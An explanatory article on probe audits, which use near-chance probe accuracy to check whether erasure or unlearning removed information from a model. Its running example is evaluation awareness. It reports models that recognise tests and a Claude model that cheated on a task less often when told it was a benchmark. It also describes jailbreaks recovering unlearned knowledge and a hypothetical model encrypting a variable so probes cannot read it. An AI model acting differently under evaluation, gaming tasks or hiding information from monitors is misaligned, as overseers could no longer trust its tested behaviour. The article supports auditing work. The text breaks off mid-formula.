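# Probe accuracy near chance as evidence that a model no longer holds a piece of information

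## What a probe audit is asked to show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen variable from a neural network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the network processes an input. Activations are also called representations or hidden states. The probe uses them to guess something about the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, whether a picture contains a lion, or whether the author is a woman. Training the probe does not change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared it to a thermometer that one can put in many places at once.

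Most probing studies use a high score to show that a layer carries a variable, whereas an audit uses a low score to show that the variable is gone. After a developer tries to remove a variable from a model, an auditor trains a probe to predict it. If the probe does no better than guessing, the auditor reports that the model no longer holds the information. This inference is an old one. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) observed that researchers take a low score to mean that a property is either absent from the representation or not usable there, which are quite different findings.

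Developers have two main ways of removing information from a model. Erasure applies an edit, called an eraser, to the activations while the model runs, so that a decoder can no longer recover the target variable. A decoder is any procedure that reads a variable out of activations, such as a probe. The eraser in *LEACE* (2023) subtracts the part of the activations that varies with the target variable and changes the rest as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a variable with two values, this removes at most one direction from a space that often has thousands. Unlearning changes the model's weights so that the model no longer has certain knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods, uses the term more broadly to include methods that leave the weights alone and intervene only at run time. It warns that these may suppress a model's outputs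 and leave the underlying representation intact.

### The basic audit, on one example

If a language model can tell safety tests from ordinary use, its good behaviour under test may not carry over to deployment. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 grew more aware of evaluations during training, and how they altered its activations to make it say less often that it was being tested. Suppose a developer goes further, edits such a model, and announces that it no longer represents whether it is being tested.

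An auditor who wants to check this starts by collecting prompts of both kinds. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed six openly available models for this variable in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They took deployment prompts from real user conversations and test prompts from benchmarks of school mathematics, truthfulness and honesty. The auditor runs every prompt through the model, stores the activations of one layer, perhaps at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and labels each prompt's activations 1 for a test or 0 for deployment.

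The auditor then fits a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot h + b$, and classifies the prompt as a test when the sum is above zero. Fitting it means finding the $w$ and $b$ with the lowest loss on the labelled examples. With the usual cross-entropy loss this is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used a cruder method on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts, and scored each prompt by how far its activations pointed along the difference.

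The auditor compares the probe's score on held-out data, meaning prompts that were not used to fit the probe or the removal method, with the chance level. The chance level is the score of the best guess that ignores the activations. For accuracy, this is the share of the most common class. If the probe distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts, chance is 50% with 500 of each, but 70% with 700 test prompts and 300 deployment prompts, because always guessing "test" would be right that often. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports erasure on three text datasets with chance levels of 53.7%, 50.1% and 63.1%. A probe accuracy of 63% would be a good result on the third dataset but a bad failure on the first two. Leakage is any above-chance prediction that remains possible after removal.

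Many audits instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt. Chance is then 0.5 regardless of the mix of classes. On one benchmark of testing and deployment questions, the probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their later experiments reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction in the same layer. Nobody had tried to remove any information from that model. If our developer had started from it, the auditor would hope to see the probe's AUROC fall from 0.816 to about 0.517.

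### Who relies on it, and why

In fairness and privacy work, auditors probe for gender, race or age in the representations behind a decision such as a credit rating or a hiring recommendation. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) is motivated by this setting. In work on hazardous knowledge, auditors probe an unlearned model for the answers to questions about biological weapons or cyberattacks. In safety testing, they probe for variables such as "this is a test", since a model's good behaviour might depend on them.

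The method takes little compute. Nguyen and colleagues fitted 480 probes across all 80 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model, and their experiments took about 40 GPU hours in total. The method also gives a single number with a natural zero point, which suits a report or a release decision.

A probe audit's main attraction is that it examines the model's activations instead of relying on its outputs. A model's answer to "does this look like a test?" is poor evidence, since the question itself suggests a test. A model can also stop outputting information that it still holds. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes image classifiers that no longer output a supposedly forgotten class, although a linear probe could still read it from their activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen at the last step of a language model. If moving the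 hidden state in some direction raises the score of every possible next word by the same amount, the final normalisation cancels the change. Anything the model encodes along that direction then has no effect on the output, but a decoder can still find it.

Researchers have treated a probe that finds nothing as strong evidence that the model no longer holds the information. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. Linear probes trained on the unlearned models scored only slightly above random, and the paper concluded that the method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how a wrong hint from a supposed expert sways a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, similarly argues that if linear and non-linear probes both fail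 to find the correct answer, the model has actively erased it. On the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, probe accuracy fell to about 5%, where guessing gives 25%. But a score that far below chance is informative, because somebody who ruled out the probe's choice and picked at random among the other three letters would be right about 32% of the time. On those questions, at least, the activations still carried some information about the right answer.

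### Five things "gone" can mean

The developer's announcement has at least five readings, and a near-chance probe bears on them very unequally.

| Reading | What the announcement then says |
|---|---|
| Unread by this probe | The auditor's probe, as trained, cannot tell tests from deployment |
| Guarded | No decoder in a stated family, such as all linear classifiers, can predict the variable better than a constant guess |
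| Independent | The activations have the same distribution in tests and in deployment, so no decoder of any kind can help |
| Absent from the weights | The model's parameters no longer hold the knowledge of what tests look like |
| Without effect on behaviour | The model acts the same whether or not it is under test |

Independence implies that the variable is guarded against every family of decoders, and guardedness against a family implies that any probe from that family will fail, apart from sampling luck. Neither implication holds in reverse. One probe can fail where a similar one succeeds. When Heidari and colleagues read the last token of Nemotron3-49B, their probe scored around chance in all but the earliest layers, but when they averaged over all the prompt's tokens, it could tell tests from deployment in the middle layers. An auditor who had tried only the last token could have accepted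 the developer's claim even though nobody had edited the model.

The definition of "guarded" has become more precise over the years. Elazar and Goldberg considered an attribute leaked if one could train a classifier to predict it with above-chance accuracy, and guarded otherwise. That leaves open which classifiers one has to try. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) made the family of classifiers part of the definition, using a quantity called usable information, which measures how much access to the activations improves that family's predictions.

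A variable can be guarded against all linear probes and still be easy to recover by other means. Suppose a model has only two activations per prompt. Test prompts fall in two tight clusters of equal size, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deployment prompts in two more, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average out at (0, 0). *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant, for any convex loss, if and only if the averages are equal, so the developer can truthfully call the variable linearly guarded. This guarantee is about loss, the quantity that training minimises, and not accuracy. A line that cuts off just the cluster at (1, 1) would still sort three quarters of these prompts correctly. The product of the two activations separates them all, since it is positive for every test prompt and negative for every deployment prompt. Ravfogel and colleagues use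 a similar four-cluster example to show how a classifier with more than two classes can recover what linear erasure had hidden. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe may mean only that a linear probe is the wrong tool for that structure.

Independence closes this gap. It requires the mutual information between the activations and the variable to be zero, $I(H;Z)=0$. For our example, that is a very strong demand. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, a classifier given only the length of the prompt already reached an AUROC of 0.584. Activations independent of "this is a test" could not carry even that much information about length, or about any other surface feature that differs between the two sets of prompts. It is hard to see how a useful model could meet this condition on prompts like these, and a developer who claims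 independence is probably claiming more than they intend.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a counterfactual to define removal from a model's weights. Suppose the information to be removed is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different from what they are now. Formally, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $\theta$ is the weights after training, $U$ is the unlearning procedure and $Y$ is the answer. This definition does not directly fit the developer's claim, because whether a given prompt is a test is a property of the input, not a stored fact. The claim would first have to be restated in terms of stored knowledge, something like the fact that a certain benchmark ends each item with four lettered options.

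An eraser can make the activations at one layer independent of the variable while leaving the knowledge in the weights, so running the same weights without the eraser restores the old model. Deeb and Roger point out that probes can also score low on unlearned models while jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, still bring the knowledge out. It is also easy to get high probe scores from a model that holds no knowledge. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained image network with random weights, and the probes still recognised handwritten digits with an error of only 2%, because the random layers passed along the digits from the input. An untrained language model would presumably pass along the wording of a test in the same way.

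A probe audit does not show whether the model still acts on the variable, which is probably what the developer's customers care about most. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model can have this property and still fail every probe audit, if it recognizes each test as a test but behaves exactly as it otherwise would. Researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so a successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information the probe found, a limitation that Belinkov stresses.

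A variable that a probe cannot read can still affect the model's behaviour. Language models compute each word from the activations at many earlier tokens. The last token of a prompt may carry no information about the variable, but later layers can still read it from the tokens before. The output is guaranteed not to depend on the variable only if the variable is independent of everything the later layers read, taken together. An audit of one layer at one position falls well short of showing this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives an example from a model built for studying awareness that it does not put into words. Four ready-made probe directions predicted the marker that this model emits at close to chance, with a median AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56, even though the marker was visible in the outputs.

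One can also measure behaviour without a probe. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small and admittedly tentative experiment on a task where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat. When peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the share of runs in which the model took the forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%.

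## What a chance score proves and what it leaves open

If the auditor's probe classifies 80% of held-out prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%, then tests can be told from deployment using the activations. If the probe gets 50% instead, the auditor has learned that one function of the activations fails to separate them, but one of the infinitely many other functions might succeed.

Write $A(f)$ for the long-run accuracy of a decoder $f$, $\hat f$ for the probe that the auditor trained, and $\mathcal V$ for the probe family, the set of functions that the probe could have represented, such as all linear classifiers. With "sup" for the highest accuracy attainable in a set,

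$$A(\hat f)\;\le\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal V}A(f)\;\le\;\sup_{\text{all }f}A(f).$$

A probe's accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. This bound is informative at 80% but not at chance, since a constant guess already guarantees chance accuracy.

A high score is valid only if the labels are right and the auditor measures it on held-out data, with enough prompts to make luck an implausible explanation. One valid high score disproves the developer's claim, no matter how many other probes score at chance. For example, the claim is false if nineteen probes score at chance but the twentieth reaches 80% and does so again on fresh prompts.

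### Three gaps

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the shortfall of a trained predictor into three parts. Let $L$ be the expected loss, $f^*$ the best decoder of any kind, $f_{\mathcal V}$ the best decoder in the family, and $f_n$ the member of the family with the lowest loss on the auditor's $n$ training examples. Averaged over random training sets, the shortfall is

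$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(f_{\mathcal V})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_{\mathcal V})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The approximation gap is large when no function in the family can do the job.

The estimation gap is large when the probe family contains a good function but there is too little training data to identify it. With 4,000 activations per prompt and 1,000 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the probe has found the right function. For linear families with $d$ weights and $n$ training prompts, the simplest bound on this gap is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

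The optimisation gap is how far the trained probe falls short of the best probe of its type. For a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, the auditor can make this gap as small as they like by running the optimiser for longer, because the problem is convex. Training a neural-network probe is not a convex problem, so a gap may remain however long the optimiser runs.

Enlarging the family of probes narrows the approximation gap but tends to widen the estimation gap. Bottou and Bousquet also show that when computing time is limited, it can be better to optimise less precisely and process more examples. This is sensible for someone building a product, but an auditor has to consider that any remaining gap pushes the score towards chance, which favours the developer.

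If the model still holds the information, the training score gives some indication of why the probe missed it. A probe that fits its training prompts but scores at chance on held-out ones probably had too little training data for its size. If it scores at chance on both, either the probe family is too small or the optimiser failed, and the scores alone do not show which.

### Two bits and their product

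The four clusters described earlier are the smallest case in which the approximation gap explains the probe's entire failure. The two activations, $a$ and $b$, are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a prompt is a test when $ab$ is +1. Neither activation is informative unless the other is known. The linear probe with the lowest expected cross-entropy loss has both weights at zero and gives every prompt a 50% probability of being a test, so more data or a better optimiser would not help. If the auditor appends $ab$ as a third input, a linear probe is right 100% of the time, even though $ab$ adds no information to the other two inputs.

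The approximation gap here is measured in loss. Accuracy is less predictable, because a line that separates one cluster from the rest is right 75% of the time, or 25% with its labels swapped. Chance imbalances in a real sample push the fitted weights slightly away from zero, which can put the boundary on such a line. A first-order calculation for large random samples gives a held-out accuracy of 50% in about 65% of cases, and 25% or 75% equally often in the rest. An auditor who fits a single probe and sees 50% might have seen 75% with a different training set, though the held-out loss would be close to that of a constant guess in either case.

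### The equal-means theorem

The linear probe fails on this example because the test and deployment prompts have equal average activation vectors, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. By the *LEACE* theorem mentioned earlier, the variable is linearly guarded exactly when $\mu_1=\mu_0$.

Equal means are enough when the loss is convex. For any linear probe, with score $w\cdot h+b$, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing every test prompt's score with the average test score cannot raise the average loss, and the same is true for deployment prompts. If the two means are equal, the two average scores are equal too, so every prompt now gets the same score. Some constant guess therefore does at least as well as the probe.

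To see why equal means are necessary, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy loss, which gives every prompt the probability $p$, the share of tests in the data. At that point the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L=-\,p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

If the means differ, a small step in the direction $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, so some linear probe beats the constant.

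An auditor can therefore look for linear leakage without training a probe, by comparing the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. In high dimensions, though, sampling noise alone can make these averages differ widely. If each of 4,000 activations is uncorrelated with the rest and has a variance of 1, and the auditor has 500 prompts of each kind, the two sample means will typically lie about 4 units apart even when the true means are identical. An eraser such as LEACE makes the means equal on the data used to fit it, so a linear probe trained on that same data cannot do better on it than a constant prediction, even if the means differ on new prompts.

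The theorem constrains only the averages. Suppose test and deployment prompts have the same average activation, but the activations of test prompts spread twice as widely around it. The variable is still linearly guarded, but a probe that measures distance from that average will detect it.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a linear yes/no rule from partly separating the classes, as cutting off one cluster does in the two-bit example. Preventing this takes a stronger condition, which Ravfogel and colleagues state in terms of accuracy. Suppose that tests and deployment are equally common, and that no linear classifier beats 50% accuracy by $\varepsilon$ or more. Their result then implies that any linear yes/no classifier built on those activations flags the two kinds of prompt at rates less than $2\varepsilon$ apart. But this condition concerns the most accurate possible linear classifier.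 The auditor's probe gives only a lower bound on that classifier's accuracy, and it was trained to minimise cross-entropy, not to maximise accuracy.

### When a large enough network still fails

With more than two bits, training becomes the obstacle. The parity of a set $S$ of bits is their product, $p_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$, which is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) explain in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a small network can compute it. Parity depends only on how many of the bits in $S$ are −1, so the network only has to fit a zigzag through $|S|+1$ points. One hidden layer of $|S|+1$ ReLU units is enough, where a ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Finding $S$ doesn't take much data either. Parity is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so someone who suspects a parity can solve for $S$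 by Gaussian elimination, using a number of examples proportional to the number of bits.

Shoshani and Shamir nevertheless prove that a standard form of gradient descent, with small random perturbations and ordinary random starting weights, does not find the solution. Unless the number of steps or the size of the network is exponential in $|S|$, the correlation between the network's output and the parity almost certainly stays below $e^{-|S|/18}$. This happens because the gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the on/off pattern of each hidden unit. For nearly all weights this correlation is exponentially small, so the gradient gives almost no direction and training amounts to a random walk.

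Some exceptional weights let a linear classifier predict parity better than chance. A unit that weights all the bits equally computes a majority vote, which correlates with parity. For 31 bits, the reverse of the majority vote matches the parity about 57% of the time. However, training from a random start is very unlikely to find such weights.

The constants in this proof are loose, so with typical settings the theorem takes effect only for parities of roughly a thousand bits. In experiments, training fails on much smaller parities. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks on the parity of a random subset of $d$ bits, using a hidden layer of $10d$ units, more than enough to express any such parity. At around $d=30$, the networks made no progress beyond chance in a reasonable time.

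A bigger network would not have solved this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider $N$ candidate targets that are uncorrelated with one another. They show that the variance of the gradient across these targets is at most $G^2/N$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient of the network's output. Thirty bits have more than a billion parities, so the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity produced the labels.

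*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes a different failure on the same kind of task. A network learned to reproduce the parity labels of its 1,000 training images but did no better than random guessing on new ones. An auditor using either this network or the 30-bit one would report a held-out score at chance, even though this network had fitted its training data and the 30-bit one had learned nothing.

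Networks do learn parities that involve only a few bits out of many, but their accuracy rises abruptly. Barak (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that learning a parity of $k$ bits out of $n$ takes about $n^{O(k)}$ steps. For most of that time, the network makes steady progress that doesn't show up in its loss or error rate. An auditor who stopped training when accuracy looked flat could therefore stop just before it jumped.

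These are failures of the training method, and another method, such as Gaussian elimination, can succeed. Extra labels can also help. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks on sets of images, each containing a line that slopes up or down, to predict the parity of the slopes in a set. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a label did far better after 2,500 training steps than networks trained only on the parity did after 20,000. When the sets contained enough images, the networks trained only on the parity made no progress. An auditor who can guess and label the intermediate variables a model computes may likewise find information that a probe trained only on the target variable misses.

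A probe may score at chance because of a poor learning rate or too few training steps. That is a more ordinary worry than a language model storing "this is a test" as the parity of thirty activations, which would be strange. Still, *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained with linear erasure in place might learn to encode the erased variable in a completely non-linear way.

### Usable information

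Shannon's mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract a variable. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of replacing each sentence with a unique integer. The integer has exactly as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of BERT, an early language model, but the integers would be almost useless to a probe.

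Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is looking. For activations $H$, a target variable $Z$ and a probe family $\mathcal V$, the usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](Z)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[H](Z)\big].$$

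Here $f[H](Z)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the true value given the activations, $f[\varnothing](Z)$ is the probability it assigns without them, and "inf" is the lowest loss attainable in the family. The family must allow every probe to ignore its input, so that the result is never negative. With equal numbers of test and deployment prompts, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always assigned 80% probability to the class it predicted and was right 80% of the time, the second term would be 0.72 bits, leaving 0.28 bits of usable information. When the family contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. For the product of two bits, usable information is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for unrestricted ones.

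Probing estimates this quantity, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, but training a probe only approximates the second infimum. Sampling error aside, a badly trained probe therefore gives too low an estimate. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a case where loss is particularly misleading. A probe that gives the correct class a probability of 51% on every prompt has perfect accuracy, but the estimate from its loss is only 0.03 bits of usable information. Scaling up a linear probe's weights could bring the loss close to zero, so a result like this would suggest that heavy regularisation or short training had limited the probe. Reporting both loss and accuracy would reveal the problem.

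Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with encrypted messages. Messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. They are noise to an ordinary text classifier without the key, so their usable information is about zero for that classifier. After decryption, the same classifier can extract the plans.

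Applying a function $t$ to the activations $H$ can increase the usable information about the variable $Z$, because $t$ may perform a computation that no probe in the family can. Decryption, for example, would add no usable information if the family already contained every function that decrypts and then classifies. Shannon mutual information cannot increase this way, because the data processing inequality guarantees that $I(t(H);Z)\le I(H;Z)$.

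Suppose layer 10 of a neural network holds the bits $a$ and $b$, each $\pm 1$, and layer 11 computes their product. A linear probe for the product is at chance on layer 10 and perfect on layer 11, although no information has entered in between. A chance score at one layer therefore does not imply a chance score at later layers. *LEACE* argues that if no decoder in a family can beat a constant, the model cannot use the variable either, provided the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are much less expressive than the model's remaining layers, so a chance score from a linear probe does not show that the model cannot use the variable.

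In principle, a model could hold information in an encrypted form that probes can't read. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that nearly every bit of the output is unpredictable to an observer limited to polynomial time, even though the output's Shannon entropy is no more than the length of the seed. A model with a key in its weights could encrypt a variable at one layer and decrypt it at a later one, and every feasible probe without the key would score at chance at the layers in between.

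Finzi and colleagues also mention restricting a family to the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. If an auditor defines $\mathcal V$ this way, the optimisation gap disappears by definition, but the chance score applies only to that much smaller family, and the auditor should say so.

Enlarging a family of probes never lowers its usable information, as long as the old and new families contain the same constant guesses, because the best loss over a larger set cannot be worse than the best loss over part of it. This property, monotonicity, applies to the best probe in each family, which training may not find. So if a neural-network probe is large enough to imitate a linear probe but scores clearly below it on the same activations, the neural network had too little data or trained badly.

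### What independence would take

Full independence means that usable information is zero for every family of probes. An auditor could establish this from knowledge of how the activations arise. If the developer overwrites a layer with the same fixed vector for every prompt, that layer is independent of everything, and no probe is needed to show it. But the model would be useless if every later computation depended on that layer. For data that come from a known algorithm, *LEACE* suggests the less destructive method of cutting the causal links between the variable and the activations. *LEACE* conjectures that, without such detailed knowledge of the data, it is intractable to edit activations so that no non-linear decoder can recover the variable while the rest of their content stays intact. Nobody has that knowledge of how real users' prompts come about.

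Samples cannot replace that knowledge. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the usable information measured on $N$ examples differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the log-probabilities and the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit random noise. Suppose the probes never give any outcome less than about 0.7% ($B=5$), and the auditor has 1,000 examples and wants 90% confidence. The second term alone is then about 1.1 bits, and a balanced yes/no variable has only 1 bit to give. Bringing that term down to 0.1 bits would take about 125,000 examples. This is a worst-case bound and real errors are usually much smaller, but even the bound is available only for a limited family. The family of all functions can fit any labels whatever, since almost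 every prompt has its own activation vector and a lookup table would do, so its complexity term does not shrink as the data grow.

Chance scores from many probes don't prove that the information is absent either. Suppose 480 fixed classifiers, as many as Nguyen and colleagues fitted in their study, each take 30 random bits as input. Parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of a classifier's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1. Beating 51% accuracy takes a correlation above 0.02, so each classifier can do this for fewer than 2,500 parities, and all 480 together for fewer than 1.2 million. There are more than a billion parities of 30 bits, so for over 99.8% of them, none of the 480 classifiers gets above 51%, even though the bits determine the target exactly.

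## Setting up the test: baselines, data splits, sample size and controls

An auditor who picks the layer, the metric or the number of prompts after seeing the scores can get a chance result from almost any model. Writing the plan down first prevents this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* froze its data splits, probes, metrics and decision rules before its main experiment. If a developer says that a model no longer represents whether it is being tested, the plan should begin with a claim that a score could disprove, such as "A linear probe trained on 10,000 of our prompts, at any layer from 20 onwards, predicts 'this is a test' on new prompts with less than 51% accuracy."

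The one point above 50% is the margin, the largest leakage the auditor will accept. Its size should depend on the harm that leakage could do. If a probe reads the variable perfectly on a share $s$ of balanced prompts and is at chance on the rest, its accuracy is $50\%+s/2$. With a one-point margin, a model can therefore pass even if the probe can read the variable from its activations on 2% of prompts, which is too many if those prompts are the tests for dangerous capabilities.

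Developers rarely state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and none had stated a margin. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did set a margin of 0.005 AUROC before computing anything, partly because a gap that small would not matter in practice and was about a tenth of the effect under study.

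*Erasing the Wrong Thing* instead based its margin on noise. It shuffled the labels, reran the attack and measured how far above 0.5 the AUROC rose by chance. This gave a margin of 0.023 on photographs of faces and 0.079 on a smaller set of chest radiographs. The paper calls this a detection margin, not a tolerance. The distinction matters because a developer who used such a margin as a tolerance could loosen it by collecting fewer examples, since noise grows as the dataset shrinks.

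### Layers and token positions

The plan lists every layer and token position at which the claim should hold. These should include layers after the edit, since a later layer can compute the variable from information that a linear probe could not combine at earlier layers. The auditor should record activations while the model reads the prompt, before it generates anything. Otherwise the probe's input could include a remark by the model that the prompt looks like a test.

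An activation vector can come from the last token or from a combination of all the tokens, and for Nemotron3-49B, whether the probe worked at all depended on that choice. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tried the last token, the mean, the maximum and the maximum over a sliding window. It used cross-validation to choose the layer, pooling method and regularisation strength, then tested the best combination on 152 separate samples.

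### Keeping the data apart

An audit needs four separate sets of prompts: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe, one to choose among probes and one to test the chosen probe. Overlap between these sets can lower a linear probe's score to chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied LEACE to the activations of four image models on photographs of faces. A linear probe trained and scored on the same photographs used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for all 85 pairs of attributes. When the training and test photographs showed different people, the linear probe reached 0.538 to 0.554, and a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903.

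The probe's training data, like its test data, must be new to the eraser. The eraser equalises the class means on the data used to fit it, so the best linear probe trained on that data is a constant. That probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on held-out prompts whether or not the information remains.

A different error produces scores below chance. Suppose the developer fits the eraser on all the prompts, and the auditor then splits the same prompts into two halves with the same mix of classes. The class means are equal over the whole set but differ slightly by luck within each half. Because these differences cancel over the whole set, they point in exactly opposite directions. A linear probe trained on one half learns the direction of that half's difference and misclassifies most of the other half. An auditor who sees 40% accuracy where guessing gives 50% should check for this error before considering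 other explanations.

Some linear leakage on new prompts is normal even when everybody keeps the data apart, because the developer can only estimate the direction to remove. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a rough ceiling for the AUROC that this error leaves behind,

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{2n\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of activations, $n$ the number of examples that fitted the eraser, $p$ the share of positives and $\Phi$ the normal distribution function. With 4,000 activations and 40,000 balanced examples, the ceiling is 0.67. A real probe would score lower, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data.

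Duplicates across splits can bias the probe's score in either direction. If the same template appears in the probe's training and test sets, the probe can use the template to predict the variable, which raises the score even if the variable isn't readable in general. If the probe's data contains near-copies of the eraser's data, the score goes down. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical machine learning, searches for near-duplicates across splits and can keep related samples together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* put all images of one person or patient on the same side of each split. Prompts are naturally grouped by template, source benchmark or conversation.

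Duplicates within the test set make the result look more precise than it is. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), Shihab, Akter and Sharma count near-duplicates as a single observation. If 400 prompts are 100 templates in four wordings each, and the probe gets all four wordings of a template right or wrong together, the auditor has only 100 independent observations, and the confidence interval is twice as wide as it would be with 400.

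### Baselines and metrics

Probe accuracy means little until the auditor subtracts the baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes an eraser, defines leakage as the accuracy of a freshly trained probe minus this baseline. It uses the absolute difference to choose between models, because accuracy well below the baseline also suggests that some information remains.

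In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the chance level is 53.7% on Bias in Bios, 50.1% on DIAL-Mention and 63.1% on DIAL-Sentiment. The target in Bias in Bios is the gender of the person in a short biography. The two DIAL datasets are sets of tweets, and their target is a dialect-based label for race. An auditor who required a score within three points of 50% would reject a constant guess on Bias in Bios and DIAL-Sentiment.

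Subtracting the majority rate from a probe's accuracy can also hide leakage. Suppose a probe on DIAL-Sentiment correctly classifies 60% of each class. Its accuracy is 60%, three points below the majority rate, but its predictions depend on the variable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, is also 60%, but its chance level is 50%. This is common because many auditors weight the classes equally when they train the probe.

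A probe can also sit exactly at the majority rate and still be informative. Take 700 test prompts and 300 deployment prompts, and a probe that gives each prompt either a high or a low score:

| Probe's score | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Share that are tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Low | 300 | 200 | 60% |

"Test" is the better guess at every probe score, so the probe's best possible accuracy is 70%, the same as guessing "test" every time. But its AUROC is 0.62, counting ties as half. The disagreement between accuracy and AUROC grows when the variable is rare. If one prompt in ten is a test and the probe's scores for tests and non-tests follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76, while the best possible accuracy is 90.1% against a baseline of 90%.

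AUROC is therefore the better main metric when the classes are unequal, with accuracy and log loss reported next to it. But an overall AUROC of 0.5 can hide leakage within subgroups, which a conditional AUROC would reveal.

### How many test prompts

On $n$ balanced test prompts, the accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. With 400 prompts, the 95% interval around 50% is plus or minus 4.9 points. With 10,000, it is plus or minus about 1 point. For AUROC, the width of the interval depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 200 prompts in each class, the interval around 0.5 is plus or minus 0.057, but with 20 prompts from tests and 380 from deployment, it is plus or minus 0.13.

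Suppose the probe can read the variable perfectly on 5% of prompts and not at all on the rest, so that its accuracy is 52.5%. Shihab and colleagues worked on a problem of the same form, in which a model has seen an unknown share of a benchmark's questions. For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, they give the approximate number of items as

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\,e}\right)^2,$$

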